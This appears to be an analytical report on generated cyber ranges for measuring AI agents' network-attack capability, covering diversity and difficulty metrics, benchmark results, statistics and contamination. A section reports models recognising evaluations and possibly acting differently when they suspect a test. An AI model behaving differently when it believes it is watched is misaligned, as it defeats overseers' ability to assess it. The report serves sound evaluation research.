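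The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, published similar advice in November in *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, give it login details that expire quickly, work out in advance how it might misuse its tools, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The agency also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards, which fits the finding that some models cheated despite an explicit ban.

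A scenario that passes every check can become unsafe later, for example when somebody registers a domain that matches its fictional company. Irregular therefore wants to recheck scenarios before every run. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a new model, often with thousands of simulations, so most of the rechecking would have to be automatic.

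## Measuring variety, difficulty and realism

A set of a thousand scenarios can be poor evidence even if each one passes every check. The scenarios may be a few problems repeated many times, too easy to distinguish one model from another, or so unlike real networks that success on them doesn't predict success elsewhere.

### Counting problems instead of scenarios

The main figure given for a collection's size is usually the largest one possible. For example, Jiang and colleagues use the name RangeBench for the 1,148 networks that passed RangeFactory's tests. The table compares RangeBench with the largest set counted for Skandylas and Asplund's generator, built at Linköping University, and with TarantuBench's web applications.

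| Collection | Headline size | What repeats | Smaller counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping generator, 12 subsystems | 11,505,024 networks | three subsystem types with six flaws each | 19,974 topologies, 18 flaws |
| RangeBench | 1,148 networks | four network sizes for each attack chain | 287 chains, 213 flaws, 5 templates |
| TarantuBench | 10,000 applications | about four applications per configuration | about 2,400 configurations |

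Which count matters depends on the skill being tested: topologies for finding a way through a network, flaws for exploiting software.

### Comparing the shapes of networks

Counts like these treat two scenarios as either the same or different, but many are partly alike. To measure structural variety, Skandylas and Asplund used NetSimile, a method that reduces a network of any size to 35 numbers. They drew each of 100 generated networks as a graph whose points are the routers, hosts, services and flaws. As Berlingerio, Koutra and colleagues (2012), in *NetSimile*, explain, the method computes seven numbers for every point, such as how many neighbours it has and what share of those neighbours have links to each other. It then summarises each of the seven across the whole graph by its median, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. (The last two describe how lopsided the values are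 and how extreme the outliers are.)

In the online shop, the web server, application server and database form a line, so they have 1, 2 and 1 neighbours, an average of 1.33. If a carelessly written firewall rule links the web server to the database, every host has 2 neighbours, which are also linked to each other. Berlingerio and colleagues measure the distance between two networks by adding up |*p* − *q*|/(*p* + *q*) over the 35 pairs of numbers. The average number of neighbours adds |1.33 − 2|/3.33 = 0.2 to the distance. The average share of linked neighbours rises from 0 to 1 and adds 1, the maximum for any pair.

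NetSimile would therefore detect the careless rule, but it doesn't account for what the points represent. A clinic with three hosts in a line has the same 35 numbers as the shop. So does a shop whose web server has a flaw that only lets an attacker read files, even though that flaw breaks the attack chain. The graphs that Skandylas and Asplund compared also leave out the locks, keys and objectives, so two networks with different storylines can have identical graphs.

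Skandylas and Asplund then looked for the combinations of the 35 numbers along which the networks differ most. Two combinations accounted for over 95% of the variation. They plotted the networks on these two axes and concluded that structural variety was high because the points were spread out. That conclusion is too strong, because the axes are scaled to fit the data and any 100 networks that are not identical will look spread out. The 95% figure may even mean that the networks differ in only about two ways. Berlingerio and colleagues had a better basis for comparison, since they plotted several kinds of real and artificial network together and could see which kinds formed groups.

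To measure variety of content, Skandylas and Asplund listed which of the possible services and flaws each of 100 networks contained, then used a program to group networks with similar lists. They again judged the variety to be high. The lists capture what the graphs miss, but the flaws in them all come from the same set of 18.

### An effective number of scenarios

A more informative result would be a single number that says how many completely different scenarios a collection is worth. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapt such a measure from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a population. The user chooses a rule that scores the similarity of any two items from 0 to 1. For *n* items, the scores form an *n* × *n* table *K*, and the Vendi score is

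exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and show how the collection divides among independent kinds of item. The score is *n* if all the items are completely different and 1 if they are all the same.

Suppose that a collection has three scenarios: a shop, a clinic and a law firm. The shop and the clinic have the same flaws but different layouts, and the law firm shares neither with them. If layout and flaws each count for half of the similarity, *K* is:

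| | Shop | Clinic | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clinic | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Law firm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing by 3 gives eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the Vendi score is exp(0.347 + 0.366 + 0.299) = 2.75. Comparing only the flaws makes the shop and the clinic duplicates, so the eigenvalues become 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score falls to 1.89. It is below 2 because one of the two kinds is twice as common as the other. Comparing only the layouts gives a score of 3. Anyone who reports a Vendi score therefore has to say how they measured similarity.

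The formula also lets us find an upper limit on some collections' scores without computing the whole table. Suppose the similarity of two RangeBench chains is the fraction of their three flaws that they share. The chains use only 213 flaws, so at most 213 eigenvalues can be nonzero, and the score cannot exceed 213 however many networks RangeFactory builds from them. By a similar measure, the Linköping generator's 11.5 million networks score at most 18. A measure that also depended on the order of the flaws would allow higher scores and would suit RangeBench better, because a flaw there may be harder to exploit from one position than from another.

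A few unusual items among many copies can be hard to detect from a single score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants that give more or less weight to rare items. For a collection of 990 copies of one network and ten networks that resemble nothing else, the ordinary Vendi score is 1.08, but a variant sensitive to rare items (order 0.1) gives 7.3. Reporting both would show that the collection has some variety, but that this variety would barely affect an average score.

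Broken scenarios can also be very varied. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. For a scenario generator, this means discarding the networks that fail their checks before calculating the score.

### Does a longer attack make a harder test?

Skandylas and Asplund measure difficulty by the number of tasks an attacker must complete to achieve every objective. They averaged this number over networks with 3 to 12 subsystems and one to three locks and objectives. The average depended on both the number of subsystems and the number of locks and objectives. A designer can therefore adjust the length of an attack in advance. But no agent attacked these networks, so the results don't show that longer attacks are harder.

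RangeBench allows a partial test, because Jiang and colleagues recorded how many of the three machines each model compromised. The strongest model, Kimi-K3, compromised the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2%, and all three in 55.7%. If each machine were as hard as the first, it would have compromised all three in only 40% of runs (0.738³). GPT-5.6-Luna compromised the first machine in 44.3% of runs and all three in 23.5%, whereas the same calculation gives 9%. Longer attacks fail more often, but extrapolating from the first machine overstates the difference. One likely reason is that a model reaches the later machines only in runs that are already going well.

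The number of compromises cannot explain why some RangeBench networks are harder than others, because every chain has exactly three. Yet success varied greatly with the size of the network and with what the researchers told the model:

| Condition | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 visible hosts, full information | 60.8% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 29.0% |
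| About 50 visible hosts, full information | 50.2% | 36.0% | 30.6% | 19.2% |
| All sizes, full information | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |
| All sizes, network map only | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| All sizes, entry address and goal only | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |

"Full information" means the map plus the services to attack, their CVEs and any passwords needed. The map alone helped only a little. Naming the CVEs may have helped partly because the models' training data covered those flaws.

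### Putting models and scenarios on one scale

Item response theory, used to analyse school exams, estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer follows the same curve as in the chess-style comparison of attackers and defenders, with the question's difficulty replacing the defender's skill. At a success rate of *p*, ability minus difficulty equals ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

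The formula, applied roughly to the averages in the table, gives Kimi-K3 a gap of 0.44 on the smallest networks and 0.01 on the largest. The additional hosts therefore raised the difficulty by 0.43. For the other three models, it rose by 0.42 to 0.54. Cutting the information down to the entry address and goal raised the difficulty by 1.76 to 1.93, about four times as much. The increases are similar across the four models, so a single scale describes these changes well.

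A generator can use such estimates to make tests harder without lengthening the attack. Withholding information takes the least work, since the network stays the same. Adding hosts is less attractive because it makes the test longer and more expensive for a modest increase in difficulty. A typical run used 51% to 74% more commands and other tool calls on the largest networks than on the smallest. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to make AgentCyTE adjust difficulty automatically.

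A single scale works less well when the tasks require different skills. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks, which involved finding and repairing flaws planted in open-source software. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%, so a Rasch model would give them nearly equal abilities. But Opus 5.5 repaired 33 projects that GPT-6 Astra failed to repair in any attempt, and the reverse was true of 17 others. Some of these differences could be due to luck, but which agent did best also varied with the type of weakness. The same models could therefore rank differently on scenarios generated only from web flaws than on scenarios generated from flaws in cryptography.

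The panel of models also limits the range of difficulty that the scale can measure. Of the 250 tasks, 20 were not solved by any agent, and the results don't show whether these tasks are just beyond the best agent's ability or far beyond it.

Human completion time doesn't have this limit, because people can finish tasks that no current model can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) combines the two approaches by modelling a task's difficulty as depending on how long it takes people and on the family of tasks it belongs to. But human time can be a poor predictor of whether an agent succeeds. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of ordinary computer use, agents struggled with 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people, but also with 44.4% of those that are easy. Human time better predicted how many steps the agents took.

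Having skilled people attempt a thousand networks would also require much of the labour that automatic generation is supposed to save. It would be more practical to time people on a few dozen networks and estimate the times for the rest from their size, flaws and information.

### Three senses of realism

A scenario can resemble a real network, resemble a real attack, or predict how well a model would do elsewhere. A generator can achieve one of these without the others.

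A realistic network resembles real ones in its layout, software and clutter. NetSimile could help to test the layout. If a program can tell generated networks from real company networks by the 35 numbers NetSimile computes for each, the generated layouts are unrealistic in some way. Berlingerio and colleagues' plots show maps of internet routing in one group and networks with random links in another. But the test needs maps of real company networks, which few companies would publish, and Skandylas and Asplund compared their generated networks only with each other. RangeFactory bases its templates on public descriptions of company networks, which may be tidier than the networks themselves.

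An attack scenario resembles real attacks when its intruder behaves as real intruders do. A scenario set in a perfect copy of a bank's network is still unrealistic in this sense if the only way in is a flaw that no intruder would choose. AURORA plans attacks from reports of real intrusions, so in principle it does better, although only about a quarter of the techniques in its attacks matched those in the original reports.

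When scenarios are used to evaluate AI, it matters most that models' results on them predict how well those models do against real companies' defences. An odd-looking network can still be useful if it meets this test. Even a convincing copy of a company is useless for this purpose if every model breaks into it, because the results then don't separate stronger models from weaker ones.

### Planted flaws and accidental ones

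The most extensive evidence on prediction comes from fuzzers, programs that feed strange inputs to other programs to crash them. The tool LAVA plants memory bugs in a program automatically, so researchers can test a fuzzer on far more bugs than they could collect. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that the planted bugs might not resemble accidental ones, and noted that fairly simple methods could find every bug in LAVA's best-known collection.

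In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested whether fuzzers that find planted bugs also find accidental ones, using eight fuzzers, 20 targets and more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the targets contained both planted and accidental bugs. They were based on the database SQLite, the network tool tcpdump and a program that identifies file types. In those three, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs and none of the 50 accidental ones, so a high score on planted bugs did not show whether a fuzzer would find the others.

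Bundt and colleagues favour the explanation that planted bugs lie close to the program's main path. LAVA traces a program as it processes an ordinary input and plants bugs along that route, because there it can confirm that some input will trigger them. By contrast, the researchers planted 97 bugs in an image decoder at the edge of the code that earlier tests had reached, with no guarantee that any input could trigger them, and the fuzzers found one.

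Scenario generators face the same dilemma when they keep only the networks that an agent has already solved.

The evidence on language models is weaker. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Juliet Test Suite, a large synthetic collection, and on code from real projects. GPT-4o was more accurate on Juliet. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, cite earlier work in which accuracy averaged 10.5% higher on synthetic data than on real data. They also point out that Juliet's file names state the type of flaw, so a model could get the answer without reading the code.

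However, errors in the real data could explain much of that gap. Korda and Evron also cite a study of widely used vulnerability datasets in which 20% to 71% of the labels were wrong. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will score only 80%. Synthetic examples can also be good training material. In *RealVul* (2024), detectors trained on artificially assembled data performed well on two common types of flaw in real web applications.

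A competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, gives more encouraging evidence. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed its 2025 final, in which seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source programs for 63 flaws. The organisers had written most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on past bugs. Conventional fuzzing under ideal conditions could find 34 of the 63. The teams' systems, which added language models, found some of the rest and 25 flaws that nobody had planted, with every team finding at least one of the 25.

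Nobody knows how many other accidental flaws the programs contained, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with the fuzzers' zero out of 50. But the result does show that systems built to find planted flaws can find real ones. They may have succeeded because the handmade flaws were better practice than LAVA's, or because the systems used language models.

These findings apply most directly to collections such as TarantuBench, where a program wrote both the application and its flaw. In RangeBench, the flaws are real and only the networks around them are artificial. None of these studies addresses how much an artificial network distorts a score.

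### When a model recognises a test

Anything artificial about a scenario can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. For example, a generated company may have an implausible name, no staff at work and exactly one vulnerable machine in every layer.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures both how often a model mentions a test unprompted and how well it can identify one when asked. The two measures can move in opposite directions. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Searching the transcripts alone would have made the newer model look less aware.

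Asking models whether a scenario is realistic can also give misleading results. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), some models treated the question itself as a sign that they were being tested.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not, though the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Interactive tests may be more convincing. In *SayDo*, the models suspected a test in 6% of interactive episodes, compared with 19% of those with a single exchange.

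None of these results comes from a cyber range. On a range, a model that recognised a test might hold back, or it might attack more freely than it would attack a real company because no one could get hurt. Either would make its score a worse predictor of how it would behave in a real attack. A more realistic environment may not solve the problem, because the task itself can reveal the test. AISI points out that models are probably not yet used for many of the high-stakes tasks that evaluators care about, so being given one is a good reason to suspect a test.

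Evaluators could test how realistic generated networks look by showing a model transcripts from generated ranges and from authorised tests of real company networks, and asking it to tell them apart. If the model did no better than chance, the generated networks would at least look real from the inside.

### Comparing generated ranges with expert-built ones

Researchers can test directly whether scores on generated scenarios predict performance elsewhere by running the same models on expert-built ranges and checking whether the scores agree. TarantuBench's developer had no budget to compare scores with other benchmarks or to test whether training on the applications improves a model's performance outside them. No published study appears to have compared generated networks with expert-built ranges this way.

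CWE-bench ranks 11 agents on 100 public tasks and 150 secret ones, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.82. This shows that the ranking is fairly stable, but because the same team made both sets by the same method, it doesn't show that the ranking would hold on anyone else's tasks.

The comparison would need many models. If 11 models gave a correlation of 0.8 between generated and expert-built ranges, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.95. With only the four models tested on RangeBench, it would run from −0.70 to almost 1, too wide to show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

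A high correlation between models' scores on generated networks and their scores on expert-built ranges could also be misleading. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so both scores would rise even if the generated networks measured only general programming skill. Researchers would have to show that the generated networks predict scores on expert-built ranges better than an ordinary programming benchmark does, preferably among models of similar overall ability. They should also run every model with the same supporting software, because it can affect scores too. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores in the DARPA final to how reliably the teams' systems kept running.

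MHBench is an inexpensive place to start, because it already contains ten topologies that people designed and 30 that a program generated. Running 11 models once on each network would take 440 attempts. At the highest cost and longest time reported for a single attempt in 2025, the total would be $6,600 in model fees and 550 hours. The same team produced both groups of networks, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement with an independent range such as AISI's Zero Energy. An independent range also has to be hard enough to separate the models, and Zero Energy no longer separates the strongest ones.

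## What generated scenarios can show about offensive AI

Most published evidence on how well AI agents attack whole networks comes from a few ranges that experts built by hand. RangeBench, a set of 1,148 networks assembled by RangeFactory, appears to be the only large generated collection used to compare models. It is more useful than the expert-built ranges for learning what makes an attack harder, but less useful for finding how far the strongest models can get.

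### The UK institute's ranges

AISI's corporate range, *The Last Ones*, has about 20 hosts in four subnetworks, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. An attack on its industrial range, *Cooling Tower*, takes 7 steps and ends at the kind of control system that runs physical machinery. In both, the attacker starts with some access to the network, which nobody defends.

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. An expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack,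 so more than half the work remained, measured by expert time. On the industrial range, no run got past step 3.

Newer models have since completed both. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish *The Last Ones*, in April 2026, and the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version also finished *Cooling Tower*. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it could finish *The Last Ones*, as four closed models had already done.

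| Model | Results published | *The Last Ones* | *Cooling Tower* | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven models | March 2026 | 22 of 32 steps | 3 of 7 steps | not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | not reported | not tested |
| Kimi-K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 runs | not reported | not tested |
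| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | not reported | not reported | no runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | not reported | not reported | 11 of 11 runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | not reported | not reported | 12 of 12 runs |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools on Zero Energy, the range with no planted route. AISI had not seen a model do this on its ranges before. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

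Twelve successes in twelve runs make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is below 78%, but they don't put a similar limit on its success rate on any other network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The router misconfiguration gave the models access, but they started without any passwords.

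AISI tracks progress by estimating the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete. In May it left its ranges out of that estimate because it had only two, and used a set of small, self-contained tasks instead. Only six of these would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models already completed nearly all of those. A generator could supply hundreds of long tasks, but someone would still have to estimate how long they take people.

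### Eight open networks and ten secret scenarios

Two other expert-built collections cover more networks. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) is one, an open collection from Fudan University. One part has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and the other has eight company-like networks with 156 internal hosts. Some of the networks contain antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder.

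GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex software, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, and more concrete hints raised those figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. The systems missed hidden pages, set off honeypots and got different results on repeated runs. They also found flaws the designers had not known about, including one in the image-generation program ComfyUI.

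Liu and colleagues give the collection's size as 266, the number of web flaws plus the number of hosts. For questions about finding a way through a network, the relevant sample size is eight, the number of networks. If a model's success rate varies across such networks with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average over eight of them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, however many hosts they contain.

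Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark whose designers study real incidents and turn the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes and what each step requires. They then build a new network around each tree. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the attacker can try to deceive, or meeting recordings in which somebody reads out a password. Irregular acknowledges that even these scenarios cannot reproduce a working company, and that it can measure only roughly how errors build up over a long attack.

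In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and completed 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. On Irregular's short network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, so those tasks barely separated the two models.

A small difference in the success rate per step can become a large one over a long attack. A model that completed each of 21 independent steps with probability 0.94 would finish the scenario about 27% of the time. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra should have finished every scenario, because it never failed a short task, but it did not. Either joining the steps is difficult in itself, or the steps in the scenarios are harder than the short tasks.

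### The same attack in four networks

For RangeBench, Jiang and colleagues tested four models in August 2026. Each model attempted every network once at each of three levels of information, for a total of 13,776 runs. Each run was limited to 300 turns and one hour. Kimi-K3 did best, completing 55.7% of the networks when given full information and 15.4% when given only an entry address and a goal. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably do much better.

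RangeBench's main advantage is that its networks come in matched sets. The four versions of each attack chain have the same flaws in the same order, and only the background machines change. A drop in score from the smallest version to the largest therefore comes from the background machines or from chance, and averaging over 287 chains reduces the effect of chance. By contrast, if a model does better on *The Last Ones* than on *Cooling Tower*, nobody can tell which difference mattered, because the two ranges differ in size, software, length of attack and type of organisation.

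AISI has run into this problem on Zero Energy, where the misconfiguration makes it hard to separate breaking in from moving around inside. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. This is also a matched comparison, but on a single network.

Extra information, which greatly raised scores on RangeBench, also raises them on hand-built networks. AgentCyberRange, which uses such networks, has information levels much like those in RangeBench, with an entry address first, then a map, then the flaws and further hints. The hints raised GPT-5.5's score on AgentCyberRange by about half, whereas Kimi-K3's score on RangeBench more than tripled. An effect measured on generated networks may therefore differ in size on hand-built ones, even if its direction is the same.

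Each model scored about 10 points lower on the largest networks than on the smallest, and the time limit may explain part of that drop. On the largest networks, the median run lasted between 57 and 64 minutes for three of the four models, so many runs ended because they reached the one-hour limit. (The recorded times include delays in reaching the model, so they can exceed an hour.) The limit can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell by about as much with a median run of only 35 minutes.

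Jiang and colleagues also report that many attacks stalled after early success. Of the runs that compromised the first vulnerable host, 24.5% of Kimi-K3's and 47.0% of GPT-5.6-Luna's failed to complete the chain. The researchers call this a "sustained-compromise gap". But all four models did better, on average, at the later hosts they reached than at the first, so the figures don't support the term's suggestion that models do worse as an attack goes on.

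Some of the later flaws may have been easier, or the runs that reached them may have been on networks that suited the model. To find out, researchers could give the model access to the second host at the start of some runs and compare these with runs in which it had to gain that access itself. Jiang and colleagues note that their experiment did not include runs that started with this access. A generator could easily add them, since it already records what access each compromise gives.

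### What a RangeBench score does not measure

RangeBench's one-hour limit makes its scores a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would have failed all 12 runs under RangeBench's rules. Folkerts and colleagues found no sign that performance had levelled off at 100 million tokens, so scores under any fixed limit probably understate what a model could do with more time or tokens.

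Refusals may also have lowered some of the scores. AISI tests models with their developers' safeguards switched off, whereas Jiang and colleagues reached the models through remote services and counted a refusal or an early stop as a failure. GPT-5.6-Luna used fewer commands than the others, with a median of 86 per run compared with 138 to 152, and its score may be partly due to refusing or stopping too early. Kimi-K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, which may explain part of its lead over GPT-5.6-Luna.

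Two of RangeBench's four models have also attempted *The Last Ones*. Kimi-K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, the same order as on RangeBench. Two models would rank in the same order half the time by chance, so this is very weak evidence that results on generated networks predict results on expert-built ones. The results do show that a model's completion rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another, since Kimi-K3 completed over half of RangeBench's networks with full information but finished *The Last Ones* once in ten attempts.

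RangeBench also cannot show the kind of research that AISI saw on Zero Energy. Every network has a known route through published flaws, and an agent has already followed it using a written guide. The software is real, so a model could find a new flaw in it, but it would rarely need to. A score on RangeBench therefore mostly measures how well a model finds and carries out known attacks in an unfamiliar network.

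### How wide the error bars should be

If RangeBench's 1,148 networks were independent, Kimi-K3's score of 55.7% would have a standard error of

√(0.557 × 0.443/1,148) = 0.0147,

or about 1.5 percentage points. But the networks come in groups of four that share an attack chain. If a model always did equally well on all four, there would really be only 287 results, and the standard error would double to 2.9 points.

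The truth is probably somewhere in between. For *N* networks in groups of *m*, with correlation ρ between results in the same group, the variance of an average score *p* is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

This is the earlier variance formula rewritten in terms of ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the variation that comes from differences between chains.

| Correlation within a chain | Equivalent independent networks | Standard error |
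|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 459 | 2.3 points |
| 1 | 287 | 2.9 points |

Nobody has published the value of ρ. It must be below 1, because Kimi-K3 completed 60.8% of the smallest networks and 50.2% of the largest, so its results on some chains differed between sizes. It could still be high, because chains were kept only if they passed the selection tests at all four sizes.

The chains are not independent either, because a typical chain shares a flaw with at least nine others. Even a correlation of 0.1 between chains that share a flaw would multiply the variance by about 1.9 and raise the standard error from 2.9 to 4.0 points.

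Sharing a template can also make chains' results correlated. RangeBench has five templates, so each chain shares its template with about 56 others. A correlation of just 0.02 between those chains, added to the effect of shared flaws, would raise the standard error to about 5.1 points. The 95% interval for Kimi-K3 would then run from about 46% to 66%, more than three times as wide as it would be if all the networks were independent.

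Which error to use depends on the claim. The smaller one is reasonable for a claim only about how Kimi-K3 does on chains built from these flaws in these templates, because such a claim doesn't treat the flaws and templates as a sample from a larger set. A conclusion about company networks needs the larger error, and five templates are too few to estimate it well.

Jiang and colleagues are more cautious. They treat the 287 chains as independent and use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of results. It gives a margin of 8.0 points for a single score and 16.0 for a difference between two scores on the same chains. With margins this wide, the effect of network size could be zero, and so could the gap between each model and the next.

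This margin is wider than it needs to be. If a chain's results at two network sizes are not negatively correlated, Kimi-K3's 10.6-point drop on the largest networks has a standard error of at most 4.1 points, so the 95% interval excludes zero. All four models also did worse with every increase in size. Shared flaws should affect this comparison less than they affect a single score, because they are present at both sizes. The effect is probably real, though it could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

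By a similar calculation, Kimi-K3's lead of 14.5 points over GLM-5.2 is unlikely to be luck, but GLM-5.2's lead of 5.0 points over DeepSeek-V4-Pro easily could be. The effect of information holds even under the cautious bound, since the smallest gain between the lowest and highest levels of information was 19 points, for GPT-5.6-Luna.

Evaluators can also use these formulas to save money. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, one run on each of the 1,148 networks would cost about $193,000, while running only one size of each chain would cost about $48,000. If ρ is 0.5, running all the sizes would lower the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.3, so an evaluator who wants only an overall score should run one size and spend the savings on new flaws or templates.

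A single run per network is also weak evidence about any particular network. When collecting training data separately, Jiang and colleagues had Kimi-K3 attack each network twice with full information, and 55.7% of the usable runs succeeded. Comparing the two runs on each network would show how often the outcome changes by chance, but they do not report that comparison.

### Whether a new network is really unseen

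A model cannot have memorised the layout, addresses and passwords of a network generated after its training, and knowing these would help it attack the network. Kimi-K3 completed fewer than one in six RangeBench networks when it had to find its own way through them. Evaluators can test this ability repeatedly by generating new networks, whereas a published range can test it properly only once.

The flaws may still have appeared in the model's training data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why full information, which includes the CVE numbers, raised scores so sharply. Researchers could test this with another matched comparison that reveals everything except those numbers. They could then compare scores on old flaws with scores on flaws disclosed after the model's training.

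Private, handmade scenarios have a weaker form of this problem. Irregular builds its networks from scratch but bases the attackers' decisions on real incidents, which security companies describe at length in published reports. The attack might therefore resemble one in a model's training data, even though the network is new.

A more serious objection is that developers can train on a generator's output. *Ten Thousand Cyber Labs for Training & Eval* states that TarantuBench's 10,000 web applications are meant for both testing and training. RangeFactory also serves both purposes. Its developers have collected 5,541 records of attacks on the RangeBench networks for possible use in training, including one successful attack, carried out with a guide, on each of the 1,148 networks. A model trained on that collection would have been trained on a solution to every network in the test.

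Setting some networks aside for testing would do little to prevent this. Suppose a developer trains on 80% of the chains and each flaw appears in exactly four chains. A flaw in a test chain is new to the model only if the other three chains that use it are also in the test set, which happens less than 1% of the time. About 98% of the test chains would contain only flaws that the model had practised on.

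The developer should therefore set aside some flaws for testing, and preferably some templates as well. Setting aside a fifth of RangeBench's flaws would leave 43 for the test, which could fill three positions in about 74,000 ways. At the 4% success rate of random selection, nearly 3,000 of those combinations would work. The test would still depend on 43 flaws, but none of them would have appeared in the model's training.

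If training on generated networks made a model better at attacking real ones, its higher score would correctly indicate a greater threat. The score is misleading when the improvement comes from learning patterns specific to the generator, such as one vulnerable machine per layer. TarantuBench's developer acknowledges that a model trained mainly on the benchmark's applications might learn security as the benchmark represents it. Testing the model on ranges from an unrelated source, before and after training, would show how much of the improvement extends beyond the generator's scenarios.

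A newly generated scenario gives a model a network it hasn't seen in training, but the model may already know the flaws in it. Once developers train on the same generator's output, the networks will soon be familiar too. New networks are still useful. AISI's researchers had never used Zero Energy before the Astra models solved it, so a memorised solution cannot explain that result.

### What developers should publish

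The people who build these collections disagree about how much to release. TarantuBench is open to anyone. Its developer argues that security tools should usually be public, but that specific unpublished flaws and the code to exploit them should not. The developer cites Kali, Burp and Mimikatz, public tools that can be used in attacks but that defenders rely on to find weaknesses, and argues that the average defender lacks the resources strong attackers have to build their own tools.

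A critic who replied to the post accepts that AI for cybersecurity has good uses but sees no reason to speed it up in particular. The critic would speed up a capability only if having it early were more useful than having other capabilities early. The critic would rather give the world time to adapt to the current level of AI hacking than rush it to the next level.

The critic's argument is stronger against training material than against tests. A test measures what models can already do, whereas 10,000 automatically graded tasks are what a developer needs to make a model better at hacking. Training on old competition puzzles has already produced sizeable gains in an open-weight model. But TarantuBench's applications each have a single flaw and are far simpler than a company network, and AI developers can make similar tasks themselves, so withholding this collection would probably delay them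 very little.

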